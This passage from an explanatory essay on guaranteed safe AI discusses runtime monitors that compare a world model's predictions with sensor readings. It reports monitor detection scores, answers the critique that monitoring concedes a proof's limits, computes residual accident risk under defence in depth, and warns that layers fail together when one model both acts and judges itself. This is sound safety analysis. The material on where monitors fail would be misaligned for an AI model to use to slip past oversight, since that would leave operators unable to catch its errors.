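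Comparing predictions with readings avoids some of these problems. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested several monitors on 700 normal recordings of a pushing task and 5,250 recordings with an artificial change. Each monitor's score was the chance that it ranked a random altered recording as more suspicious than a random normal one. Prediction error scored 0.982 and ensemble disagreement 0.828. A combined monitor raised fewer alarms for small bumps, compressed movements and slight rotations than for altered commands.

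Ward and colleagues found the opposite: the model's stated uncertainty caught 95.1 per cent of failures and prediction error caught 87.5 per cent. The tests are hard to compare because Ward and colleagues took uncertainty from a single model, not from disagreement in an ensemble. Or's test also favoured prediction error, since each change altered either the robot's position or its command but not both, which creates the mismatch that prediction error measures. Neither signal is clearly better, and a monitor can use both.

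### Does a monitor undermine the guarantee?

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI support monitoring but see a contradiction in the proposal. They argue that a monitor would be unnecessary if a proof guaranteed safety, so anyone who plans for one is conceding that the guarantee holds only while the model is right.

Advocates can accept this, since their definition always made the guarantee relative to a world model. Using several layers of protection, or defence in depth, is normal in engineering, and both reactor regulators and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it. The proof covers untested combinations of known variables, while the monitor checks for signs that the list of variables or their limits are wrong.

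The reply is right, but it changes which risk figure people should quote. Suppose a proof puts the yearly risk at one in a million if the model is right, and the model fails dangerously once in 100 years. The monitor catches 95 per cent of those failures, and the backup works in 90 per cent of the cases it catches. Together they prevent 85.5 per cent of the accidents, leaving one in about 690 years. That makes the system roughly seven times safer, but the remaining risk is still more than a thousand times the figure in the proof. It depends almost entirely on the two percentages, which engineers can estimate only by testing on failures they know about. Advocates proposed proofs because they considered such testing inadequate on its own.

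The layers may also fail together. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this can happen when one model both chooses actions and judges them, because the two functions share data and internal representations. A separate monitor with its own sensors is safer but costs more.

An operator who uses a proof to run closer to the limits also leaves the monitor less time to detect that the model is wrong. If the reservoir's owner normally stops filling at 8 metres, the level would need almost three more minutes to reach 8.8 metres, the highest point at which the decision module would allow another minute of filling. An owner who fills to 8.8 metres every day gives up that time, which the monitor might have needed.
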